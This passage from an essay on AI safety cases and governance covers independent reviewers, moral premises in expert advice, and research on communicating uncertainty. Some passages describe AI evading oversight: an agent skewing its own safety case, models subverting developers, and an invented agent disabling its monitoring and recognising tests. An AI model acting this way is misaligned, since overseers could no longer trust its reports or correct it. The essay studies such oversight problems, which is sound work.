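The sketch had to describe a general class of systems, since there is no particular superintelligence to examine. It relied on theory and indirect evidence instead of direct measurements, and nearly all the uncertainty came from ignorance rather than chance. The team could still break the argument into claims and identify the ones with weaker support. For example, a legislator could ask for the evidence for and against the claim that training gives AI systems goals nobody intended. Misbehaviour in tests supports the claim, but simple extra training has removed some of that misbehaviour,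 which is a reason to doubt it.

The book argues that if a superintelligence understood people far better than they understood it, they couldn't understand it well enough to contain it. Barrett and colleagues remark that an inability to understand such a system "may itself be a useful thing to understand". Under their method, a gap in understanding is a reason not to approve if the decision depends on it and nobody can fill it or justify leaving it to someone else. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's caution without requiring anyone to accept that everyone will die. It doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would be that hard to understand, which optimists dispute.

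Neither trial shows that the method improves decisions. The team devised tests for all four things and all five abilities, but nobody has taken them, and no real director or minister took part. We therefore don't know whether the tests can distinguish a person who understands a safety case from one who has rehearsed the answers. The team reports that drafting the statements made its members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. That result is plausible, though it is modest and comes from the people who designed the method.

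### A long document can look sound

A safety case can miss serious dangers when people treat it as paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger that destroyed it and had left a large share of the known hazards unresolved. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and used the safety case to document this.

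Barrett and colleagues warn of the same problem, which they call *pathological coherence*. An author can make an argument coherent by leaving out awkward facts, playing down dissent, or defining "the system" to exclude the problem. An AI agent that helps to write its own safety case could do this too, by mistake or deliberately.

Their tests are meant to catch a director who has merely been impressed. But a director of a large company can't test every claim. She will rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The team leaves open how she could justify trusting the whole chain. She could at least choose one claim herself, without warning, and ask someone to take her through the evidence for it, down to the raw test results. If nobody can, she has some reason to doubt the other claims too.

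A safety case may also omit a danger because nobody thought of it. thezvi worries about this in OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on listing the risks, and Wei Dai has the same worry about obscure problems. The team in the robotics trial partly addressed this by comparing its safety case with official guidance on human employees who betray their organisations. It noticed two dangers it had missed: the agent might influence employees, or help another wrongdoer get into the company's systems. A comparison with another field can find only dangers that field already knows about, but it takes little effort.

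### The author wants approval

The company that writes a safety case usually wants its system approved. Even honest staff may stop looking for problems once they have enough to get it approved. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

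OpenAI's guidelines contain some good answers to this. 卜 reports that a colleague who did not help write the safety case must write a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and that the training team must respond. The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. This is much better than asking authors to find their own mistakes. The robotics team checked its own draft for suppressed doubts and found none, which may be right, but it was poorly placed to notice them. Still, OpenAI employs the dissenter and all the reviewers. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

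Independent reviewers are a more convincing answer, if they can see enough. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside research groups, whose work it also counts towards the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims that one of these groups, Apollo Research, will test: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it in use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. A director could understand all four claims and what it would mean if one failed.

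Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details. Another group, Transluce, will see safety case documents for only about six weeks and can't publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and that none of the groups seems to have the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. thezvi adds that none of the groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

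These are reasons to read the reviewers' reports carefully rather than dismiss them. A board that receives one should ask what the reviewers requested but didn't get. If the refusals cluster around one claim in the safety case, that claim has had no independent review, regardless of the summary's findings on the others.

### Moral premises have nowhere to go

The format relies on attaching evidence to claims, which isn't possible for some of the most important claims about alignment. Buhl and colleagues restrict their imagined system to technical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. This is sensible for a first attempt, because debate needs judges who can recognise a correct answer. But the sketch therefore couldn't support using the system to decide whose interests a model should serve.

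The argument still contains value judgements, in words like "acceptable". Somebody chose the robotics company's limits of $10 million and one chance in 10,000, and somebody decided to count injuries to its employees separately from its losses.

Deciding who bears the burden of proof is also a moral choice. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, so the system stays off if the argument fails. Like a halt to development, that rule delays medical research, and the safety case will leave out this delay unless someone adds it.

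Supporters of safety cases can reply that the format at least gives authors a place to state these choices. An author can write "we count harm to customers and bystanders, and do not count harm to the AI system" as an assumption, and name the person who made it. Barrett and colleagues go a little further by requiring the decision-maker to explain her choice of question to the people who will bear the consequences, who can then object. An independent reviewer can confirm that the developer kept to the assumption, but has no way to test whether it was the right one.

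## Who should answer the moral questions

If no reviewer can test whether a safety case protects the right people, someone has to make that judgment. Specialists could do it, since they already write the safety cases. Many scientists would rather report the facts and leave value judgments to officials whom voters can remove. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can separate the two.

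### Whether experts can leave values out

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in those terms.

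Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should state the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on that probability. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. A vet might reasonably use it on a pet monkey even though a doctor would refuse to give it to a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe makes the wrong decision for one of them.

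Jeffrey shows the arithmetic with a frozen lake. Suppose the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so the skater should go. If the soaking is five times as bad, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1, so the skater should stay off. The skater needs a scientist to estimate the odds, but not to judge how bad a soaking would be.

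Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the claim that the probability is 80%, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey counted this among the strongest objections to his own view. He conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but denied that they would save Rudner's.

Heather Douglas thinks values enter even earlier, when scientists record their data. Her example in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. If a scientist calls too many doubtful slides cancerous, regulators may impose needless rules, and if she calls too few cancerous, they may leave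 people exposed to a poison. One re-examination, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas argues that estimating the uncertainty only "pushes the value judgments back one level", because someone must decide whether the estimate is reliable enough.

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the older ideal by pointing out that scientists can make weaker claims. They can report a range instead of one reading of the slides, or say what follows *if* the doubtful slides count as cancer. He thinks they can keep qualifying a finding until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns, which officials rely on without question. Douglas would answer that ignoring even a tiny remaining doubt is a moral judgement, which may be true but hardly matters for a claim like "coal burns".

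A more practical difficulty is that an adviser can make a claim certain by making it too vague to be useful, as in "This model might cause harm." Advisers therefore have to consider what the reader will do with a claim when they decide how much to qualify it and which of many possible ranges to show. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* extends Rudner's argument to the form in which scientists have to give their advice. For example, a climate scientist who puts a probability at about 90%, but isn't sure which side of 90% it falls, has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" on the climate panel's scale. Her choice may depend on which mistake she would rather make. In recent decades philosophers of science have moved towards giving values a larger role, according to Stamenkovic (2024), but they haven't settled the dispute.

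### "This model is safe to release"

A hypothetical example shows what each side gets right. A company will release a model only if it deceives users in fewer than 2% of conversations. Its graders read 1,000 test conversations and find 10 clear deceptions. In another 40, the model says it has checked a document when it has read only part of it, and the graders can't agree whether that counts as deception.

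| What the adviser writes | What she has decided for the board |
|---|---|
| "This model is safe to release." | How to count the 40 cases, how much deception is acceptable and how sure to be |
| "The model is very likely to deceive users in fewer than 2% of conversations." | How to count the 40 cases |
| "The model deceived users in 1% of test conversations, or 5% if we count 40 doubtful cases." | Much less, though she has still chosen what to test and which doubts to mention |

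Jeffrey's and Betz's arguments can't justify the first sentence, because "safe" means that the risk is low enough to accept, but they do show how to replace it. By Douglas's argument, the second sentence isn't good enough either, because a board that reads it won't learn about the 40 conversations. The directors can see from the third sentence exactly where their own judgement matters. If the graders had disagreed about only 4 conversations, the rate would have been at most 1.4%, and the adviser could have put them in an appendix.

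Jeffrey's solution also works less well for AI than for a vaccine. The doctor and the vet can each decide for themselves. But releasing a model to the public creates risks for people who never chose to use it, including anyone a customer might use it to defraud, so somebody has to decide on their behalf.

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several sets of policies that serve different goals. This leaves open who chooses among those sets.

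### Specialists set out the options and officials choose

The IPCC, the climate panel, tried this approach in its 2014 report on cutting emissions. Co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators at the Berlin meeting where governments approved the summary, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

Two moral philosophers helped to write the report. One of them, John Broome of Oxford, worked on its chapter on ethics and economics, *Social, Economic, and Ethical Concepts and Methods* (Kolstad, Urama and colleagues, 2014). The chapter explains that natural science alone can't determine how much climate change is "dangerous", and it describes the disputed parts of the discount rate as moral choices. It doesn't say how countries should share the cost of cutting emissions. Charles Kolstad, who co-led the chapter,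 said some people had expected a definitive answer to that question, and he called this "wishful thinking" (*What Can Scientists Say about Ethics and Economics of Combating Climate Change?*, Scientific American).

In *A philosopher at the IPCC* (2014), Broome describes how delegates from 107 countries went through the 30-page summary one sentence at a time, keeping a sentence only if nobody kept objecting to it. Broome's section went to a smaller room, where the authors and some of the delegates spent three and a half days on one page, which grew to three. They argued mainly over whether to mention a "right to development", as developing countries wanted. One delegate warned the authors that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. They replied that they would then be free to go to the press, and that deleting all the ethics would embarrass whoever did it.

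The paragraphs on ethics survived, though Broome calls them "mauled". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the authors had already dropped a paragraph on sharing the effort fairly while revising the draft. The governments' most dramatic cut was to factual material in the draft, charts of emissions by countries' income group. These showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply over the previous decade. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on removing the charts, and then every reference to the parts of the main report that mentioned income groups. The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection but didn't get one. King notes in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* that the economist Giovanni Baiocchi had made the accusation before Broome.

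*The ethics of climate change*, a University of Oxford submission on the impact of Broome's research, gives a more triumphant account. It credits him with getting every government to accept that climate policy involves value judgements, which some had previously refused to do. It also claims they all agreed that economists should apply *distributional weights*, which count a pound as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. This second claim goes too far, because the approved sentence says that certain ethical theories imply such weights, and the chapter behind it says only that they "may be advisable".

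So the governments accepted a general statement about values but removed evidence that might have affected who should pay. In Edenhofer's comparison, the navigators had edited the map. The main report kept the charts, but it is 2,000 pages long and Broome doubts that anyone will read it all. Officials are entitled to choose among moral options, but they shouldn't control which facts are presented with them. Likewise, directors who receive an auditor's report under the White House accord should be free to reject its advice, but not to remove its findings.

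### A committee draws a line

Sometimes two moral positions are so far apart that officials don't want to adopt either. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, British researchers wanted to study human embryos left over from treatment. Some people thought an embryo was a person from conception, and others thought it was a cluster of cells. Those beliefs can't be reconciled, but people who hold them might still compromise on what the law should allow.

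In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo, but declined to say when a person begins to exist. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. Some people took this to mean that no individual exists before then. Others could accept the limit simply because it was clear and easy to apply.

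Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients campaigned for several more years before Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law in 1990.

The limit lasted partly because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams managed about 13 days and stopped. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days. Critics can fairly say that the limit moved as soon as it got in researchers' way. Its defenders can answer that 14 days was always a decision rather than a scientific finding, and that Parliament would have to approve the change in public.

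A committee could draw similar lines for AI, such as how long an agent may work before a person reviews what it has done. People who disagree about whether AI might take over could all accept a limit of eight hours. But an AI agent can do far more in eight hours than it could a year ago, whereas an embryo on its fourteenth day is the same now as it was in 1984. The EU's AI Act has the same difficulty as algorithms improve, because it draws its line for models that may pose "systemic risk" at 10^25 computing operations in training. A line for AI therefore needs a review date and someone to check whether the number still separates what it was meant to separate.

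### Specialists grade the evidence and the law takes precautions

Whether a crab can feel pain is partly a scientific question, but nobody knows how to answer it with certainty. In 2021 the British government was preparing a law on animal sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. The bill covered only animals with backbones, and the government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch and a team at the London School of Economics whether it should also cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives.

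The team reviewed over 300 studies using eight criteria. Some criteria concern the body, such as whether the animal has receptors that detect injury and brain regions that combine information from different senses. Others concern behaviour, such as whether it tends its wounds or weighs avoiding harm against something else it wants. In one experiment, hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were less willing to leave a kind of shell they preferred, whereas a simple reflex wouldn't depend on the shell's quality.

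Birch's team graded its confidence that each group of animals met each of eight criteria for sentience. It had high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven, which it called "very strong" evidence of sentience. True crabs met five, which counted as "strong" evidence. Many shrimps scored lower, often because hardly anyone had studied them. The team recommended protecting all these animals anyway, because a lack of studies is not evidence that an animal feels nothing.

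The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 followed this advice. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered the effects of their policies on animals, but it doesn't ban boiling lobsters alive. Parliament took a mild precaution on incomplete evidence, without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Whether it should have gone further depends on how much a lobster's possible pain matters compared with a restaurant's convenience, and the eight criteria don't measure that.

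In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes that experts identify the cases where sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. A panel of randomly chosen members of the public would then discuss which precautions are proportionate. The panel would ask whether a precaution is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than necessary, and fits with how society treats similar risks. Birch divides the work this way because experts know more about crabs than other people do, but have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept on a crab's behalf.

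The division isn't perfectly clean, because "irresponsible to ignore" is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. The experts also choose most of the evidence the panel hears. But panel members can question the experts over several days, which voters in a referendum can't, and unlike politicians, they don't need donations for the next election.

The panel would have much worse evidence about AI systems. A language model has learned from human writing about pain, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the *gaming problem*, and it makes behavioural tests designed for crabs unreliable for chatbots. Experts might have to tell the panel that they can't yet grade the evidence.

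The public can help more easily with questions about how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained an experimental model on the results. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experiment showed that a developer can use public views in training. But the participants voted on short statements online, without the evidence and discussion that Birch's panels would have, so their views may not have been well considered.

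### Principles that people who disagree can accept

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2020 paper that people working on alignment should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even if someone found that theory, he argued, others would reasonably reject it, and a developer who imposed it on them would be dominating them.

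He considers several ways of doing this. One is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons. For example, Christians, Muslims and atheists may all support a right not to be tortured. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows whether they will be rich or poor, or which religion they will follow. A third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method.

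This approach works well in some cases. For example, a believer and an atheist can both accept that an AI medical assistant should never lie to a patient. It works less well when a patient refuses treatment on religious grounds, because even letting the patient decide favors one moral view over another.

A more serious objection is that people who will live in 2100 can't accept or reject principles for AI now, and lobsters never will be able to. Broome makes a related point in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) about economists who take their values from people's preferences. He argues that even if this were right in general, it would be wrong to count only the present generation's preferences. Designers can imagine future people behind the veil of ignorance, and perhaps lobsters and AI systems too, but then they have to decide who belongs there, which is one of the moral questions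 they hoped to avoid.

Gabriel can reply that any developer has to start somewhere, and that starting from its own moral theory would be worse. This is a good reason for developers to seek wide agreement and to avoid choices that later generations can't undo. But wide agreement doesn't make the principles correct, since very large majorities have been wrong before about whose interests matter morally.

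### What Anthropic's constitution leaves open

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document used in training that describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic is unusually open about moral uncertainty and asks Claude to approach ethics without a fixed theory, treating moral questions with the same rigour and humility as unanswered scientific ones. But Claude answers people every day, so the company has had to settle many of these questions in practice.

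| Question | What the constitution leaves open | What Anthropic does in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Do moral questions have correct answers? | Whether ethics is objective, depends on culture or rests on a confusion | Asks Claude to use words like "good" in their ordinary sense |
| Does Claude have interests that matter? | Its moral status, which is "deeply uncertain" | Trains and sells Claude, with some precautions such as keeping the weights of retired models |
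| Should an AI system resist human control if that would be right? | How much good would be lost if it never did | Asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, even then |
| How much do animals matter? | How to weigh their welfare against other things | Includes the welfare of non-humans among the things Claude should consider |

The most useful admission is in the third row, where Anthropic accepts that its rule could lead to a bad outcome in some cases. It explains that it wants the rule anyway because nobody can yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgement are good enough to trust. A reader who disagrees can see which premise to dispute, and could argue, for instance, that the people overseeing Claude are less trustworthy than the company assumes.

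But she can't do much more than argue. Anthropic asked outside experts for comments, but it made the final choices, and no legislature or citizens' panel approved them. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainstream, generally available models. A regulator who wants to know which values guide a specialised model for a government customer would have to ask separately.

The constitution also can't show how the trained model behaves. Suppose someone asks Claude how to cook a live lobster. It could give the recipe, suggest stunning the lobster first, or explain why some people object. Each reply gives a different weight to the lobster's possible pain, and the constitution doesn't specify which is right. Anthropic could put a few hundred such questions to each new model many times and publish the answers beside the constitution. If Claude suggested stunning the lobster 95% of the time,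 readers would know that it usually gives millions of users the same answer to a question the company describes as open.

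## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many advisers would be nervous about admitting as much doubt to a minister as Anthropic admits in its constitution for Claude, because the minister might stop listening or turn to someone who sounds more certain.

People who favour stating conclusions plainly can cite some psychological evidence. Speakers are often more persuasive when they sound confident, an effect psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Persuasion researcher Lauren Howe describes it in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* People who favour disclosure worry more about concealment. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust "begins to erode" once people suspect that someone is keeping information from them for their own good.

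Researchers have tested the first fear much more than the second, probably because adding a sentence of doubt to a text is easier than arranging for people to discover that something was kept from them.

### Ranges and vague caveats

The best-known tests are the five experiments, with 5,780 people, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. In the unemployment text, an official report estimated that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group read only that estimate, another also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read, instead of the range, that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher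 or lower".

Everyone then rated the number and the report's writers from 1 to 7. These are the averages across the three topics:

| Added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either rating. The vague caveat lowered trust in both the number (d = 0.75) and the writers (d = 0.28), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If we compared a random person who read the bare estimate with a random person who read the caveat, the first would trust the number more about 70% of the time and the writers more about 58% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

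Lower trust in the number isn't necessarily bad, since people should rely less on a figure that may be wrong. But it is a problem if readers also trust the writers less for being honest. The caveat also made the number seem more uncertain than the facts justified. The range was only about 5% either way, but readers of the caveat had to guess how wide it was, and they rated the number as much more uncertain than people who saw the range did.

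In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide and others a range twice as wide. This hardly affected how uncertain they thought the number was. A range may reduce trust only slightly partly because readers don't know how to interpret it. An adviser who gives a board a range should also say whether it is wide enough to change the decision.

In the third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues compared several wordings in a news story about unemployment falling by 116,000. Calling the figure "an estimated 116,000" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" made them notice it without significantly lowering their trust. Giving the same range without the central figure did lower trust in the number. No wording made the civil servants responsible for the figures seem less trustworthy than the number alone did.

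The fourth experiment used migration figures, which people in Britain argue about more. Only an explicit but vague caveat lowered trust in the number. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

In the pooled results of the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by d = 0.15 and trust in the source by a negligible d = 0.03. The vague caveat lowered them by d = 0.55 and d = 0.21.

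The last experiment used a live BBC News article in October 2019, which reported that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". That range includes 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all. Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but there was no significant change in their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness 5.28 out of 7. A company reporting on its own AI model may start with less goodwill.

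### The same test during the pandemic

People may be calm about unemployment figures because the figures matter little to most of them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 on the seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague caveat lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 and trust in its producers by 0.12. The results varied little between countries, though the range lowered trust more in South Korea than elsewhere.

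Claims about AI are often forecasts, and admitting uncertainty about a forecast might affect trust differently from admitting it about a present fact. Kerr and colleagues showed 2,309 people in Britain figures for COVID-19 deaths, either in the past week or in the week to come. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Ranges around forecasts didn't lower trust any more than ranges around figures for the past week. But people who saw the forecast with its range thought it no more uncertain than did people who saw only the single number, even though the top of the range was nearly double the forecast. This makes the result less reassuring, because some readers may have kept their trust only by failing to notice the uncertainty.

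Admitting uncertainty did not *raise* trust in either study, although some advocates of disclosure hope it will. In a newer meta-analysis of 28 studies, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found none individually. They also point out that most of the studies used made-up situations with no real communicator.

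An average effect close to zero can hide opposite reactions. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes studies in which 25–49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. On a board of ten, one or two directors might take a range as evidence that the adviser is incompetent. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a source seem to have more integrity but less competence, which would help explain why the overall effect is so often close to zero.

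### Why two reviews disagree about ranges

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 48 publications, containing 68 experiments, by the kind of uncertainty people read about. Expert disagreement caused most of the harm, with negative effects in 17 of the publications and positive main effects in none. Ranges and probabilities, which Gustafson and Rice call technical uncertainty, had positive effects or no effect.

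*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged the results of 43 articles and found that technical uncertainty had a small negative effect on attitudes.

| What people read | Gustafson and Rice | Guo and colleagues: credibility (d) | Guo and colleagues: attitudes (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | Often negative, never positive | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |
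| Technical uncertainty, such as a range | Positive or none | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Something is unknown | Mixed | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |

The reviewers' findings on ranges conflict partly because they classified the same words differently. Guo and colleagues count a phrase like "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as technical uncertainty, while Gustafson and Rice treat it as an admission that something is unknown, so the harm from vague caveats appears in a different row of the table.

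The two reviews also used different methods. Gustafson and Rice counted statistically significant results, while Guo and colleagues averaged the sizes of the effects. An effect can be too small to detect in single experiments and still appear in the average, as the loss of trust in numbers did when van der Bles and colleagues pooled their results. The newer review also includes studies from the pandemic.

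The figure of −0.15 for attitudes rests on only three studies, and the effect is small. If one randomly chosen person read a statement of uncertainty and another did not, the one who did not would have the more favourable attitude about 54% of the time. An effect that small does not justify leaving a range out of a report.

The finding on expert disagreement matters more for alignment, but Gustafson and Rice count it as a negative effect when people come to think that scientists are less certain. That belief would be mistaken about whether vaccines cause autism, because scientists agree that they don't. However, a legislator who learns that experts disagree about alignment and concludes that the field is unsure has understood correctly.

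Someone who is told only that experts disagree may believe whichever experts suit her. One experiment in the review found that reports of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another, people who were also told how the evidence was weighted came away with a more accurate view of how much scientists agreed. Advisers on AI could likewise say roughly how many experts hold each view and why.

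### When the doubt has no upper limit

A range shows readers how wrong a number might be. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues tested what happens when scientists admit that they can't say how wrong it might be. A representative sample of 1,174 American adults read that global warming would raise sea level by about 4 feet over the next century. Some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

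Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that giving people both the best and worst cases raised the share with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving the worst case alone brought no such gain. Half of the sample then read that storm surges "could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways". This removed the gain among people who had seen both cases. Stanford News reports that their share with high trust fell to 4.9 points below that of people who had read only the single estimate, though the paper's abstract states only that the benefit disappeared.

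The storm statement admitted ignorance and also added bad news. People may have reacted to hearing that things could be worse but not better, which would fit the disappointing result when only the worst case was given. The experiment can't show whether they reacted to that or to the admission of ignorance.

Uncertainty about alignment is more like the uncertainty about storm surge than the uncertainty about the 4 feet of sea-level rise. A developer can give a range for how often the invented agent tries to disable its monitoring, based on its 2 attempts in 1,000 test runs. But if the agent recognised the tests, nobody can put an upper limit on how much worse it might behave in real use. The experiments on unemployment and COVID-19 tested the effect of admitting doubt about a number (direct uncertainty), not doubt about the evidence behind it.

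The forecasts of catastrophe have a related problem. The estimates of 0.1% from sceptical forecasters and 25% from worried ones are the opinions of two groups, so the truth could lie outside them, even though they look like a best and a worst case. There is also no agreed central figure. A legislator hears experts disagreeing, which is the kind of uncertainty that did the most harm in Gustafson and Rice's review. An adviser on alignment who is honest about this uncertainty may therefore lose trust that a climate scientist with a good range would keep.

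Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable limits and avoid overwhelming the public with uncertainty that nobody can quantify. That may be reasonable for sea levels, but a report on the agent would then give the range and omit the most important uncertainty, which is whether the agent recognised the tests.

An adviser might do better to explain the doubt. In an experiment on earthquake risk that Gustafson and Rice describe, people trusted scientists more when an estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. Another experiment found that readers trusted cancer researchers and journalists more when reports of the research included its limitations. "The agent may have recognised the tests, and we are building better ones" gives the reader a reason for the doubt and something to ask about next year, which "There is some uncertainty" does not. These experiments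 differ from the ones on vague caveats in too many ways to prove that the explanation accounts for the different results, but an adviser loses little by giving one.

### Trust after the bad news

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes. They therefore test the immediate benefits of sounding confident better than the benefits of disclosure, which depend largely on what happens when people find out that the experts were wrong.

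*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which participants read a government representative's statement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One version sounded certain and the other admitted uncertainty. The uncertain version didn't necessarily reduce trust at first. When participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the statement had suggested, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had read the uncertain version.

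An invented example illustrates when this protection is worth a small initial loss of trust. Suppose a minister's trust in an adviser is 5.0 out of 7 if she sounds certain and 4.8 if she admits doubt. If bad news arrives, trust falls to 3.5 in the first case but only to 4.0 in the second. Even if the adviser cares only about the minister's trust, she should admit doubt when the chance of bad news is above about 29%. In AI that chance is often high. Many people who called the latest models well contained in June 2026 would have had to explain that claim by August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

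### Whether openness can mislead

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. The conclusion is alarming, but his reasoning deserves an answer. He says that most people can't check scientific claims, so they judge scientists partly by their own idea of how good science works. If that idea is wrong, openness about good science can lead them to reject a true conclusion.

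The same thing could happen in AI testing. Suppose a company publishes its testers' messages, and in one of them a tester proposes discarding 40 runs because the test software crashed. This is ordinary practice, but a legislator who believes that proper scientists never discard data will think she has found a cover-up and may reject a sound result.

*Lying increases trust in science* describes a related pattern, in which openness about good news increases trust and openness about bad news reduces it. It attributes this pattern to the public's belief that science is infallible. The article proposes teaching people how science really works, so that they no longer see an admitted mistake as a scandal. It doesn't recommend lying, despite its title.

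Joshua Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* rejects John's position as paternalism that would let experts lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust. Alfred Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, although they had no good evidence for this. Moore argues that experts often don't trust lay people, and the doctors show how badly experts can misjudge them. An adviser who hides her doubts because she thinks a minister can't cope with them could be making the same mistake.

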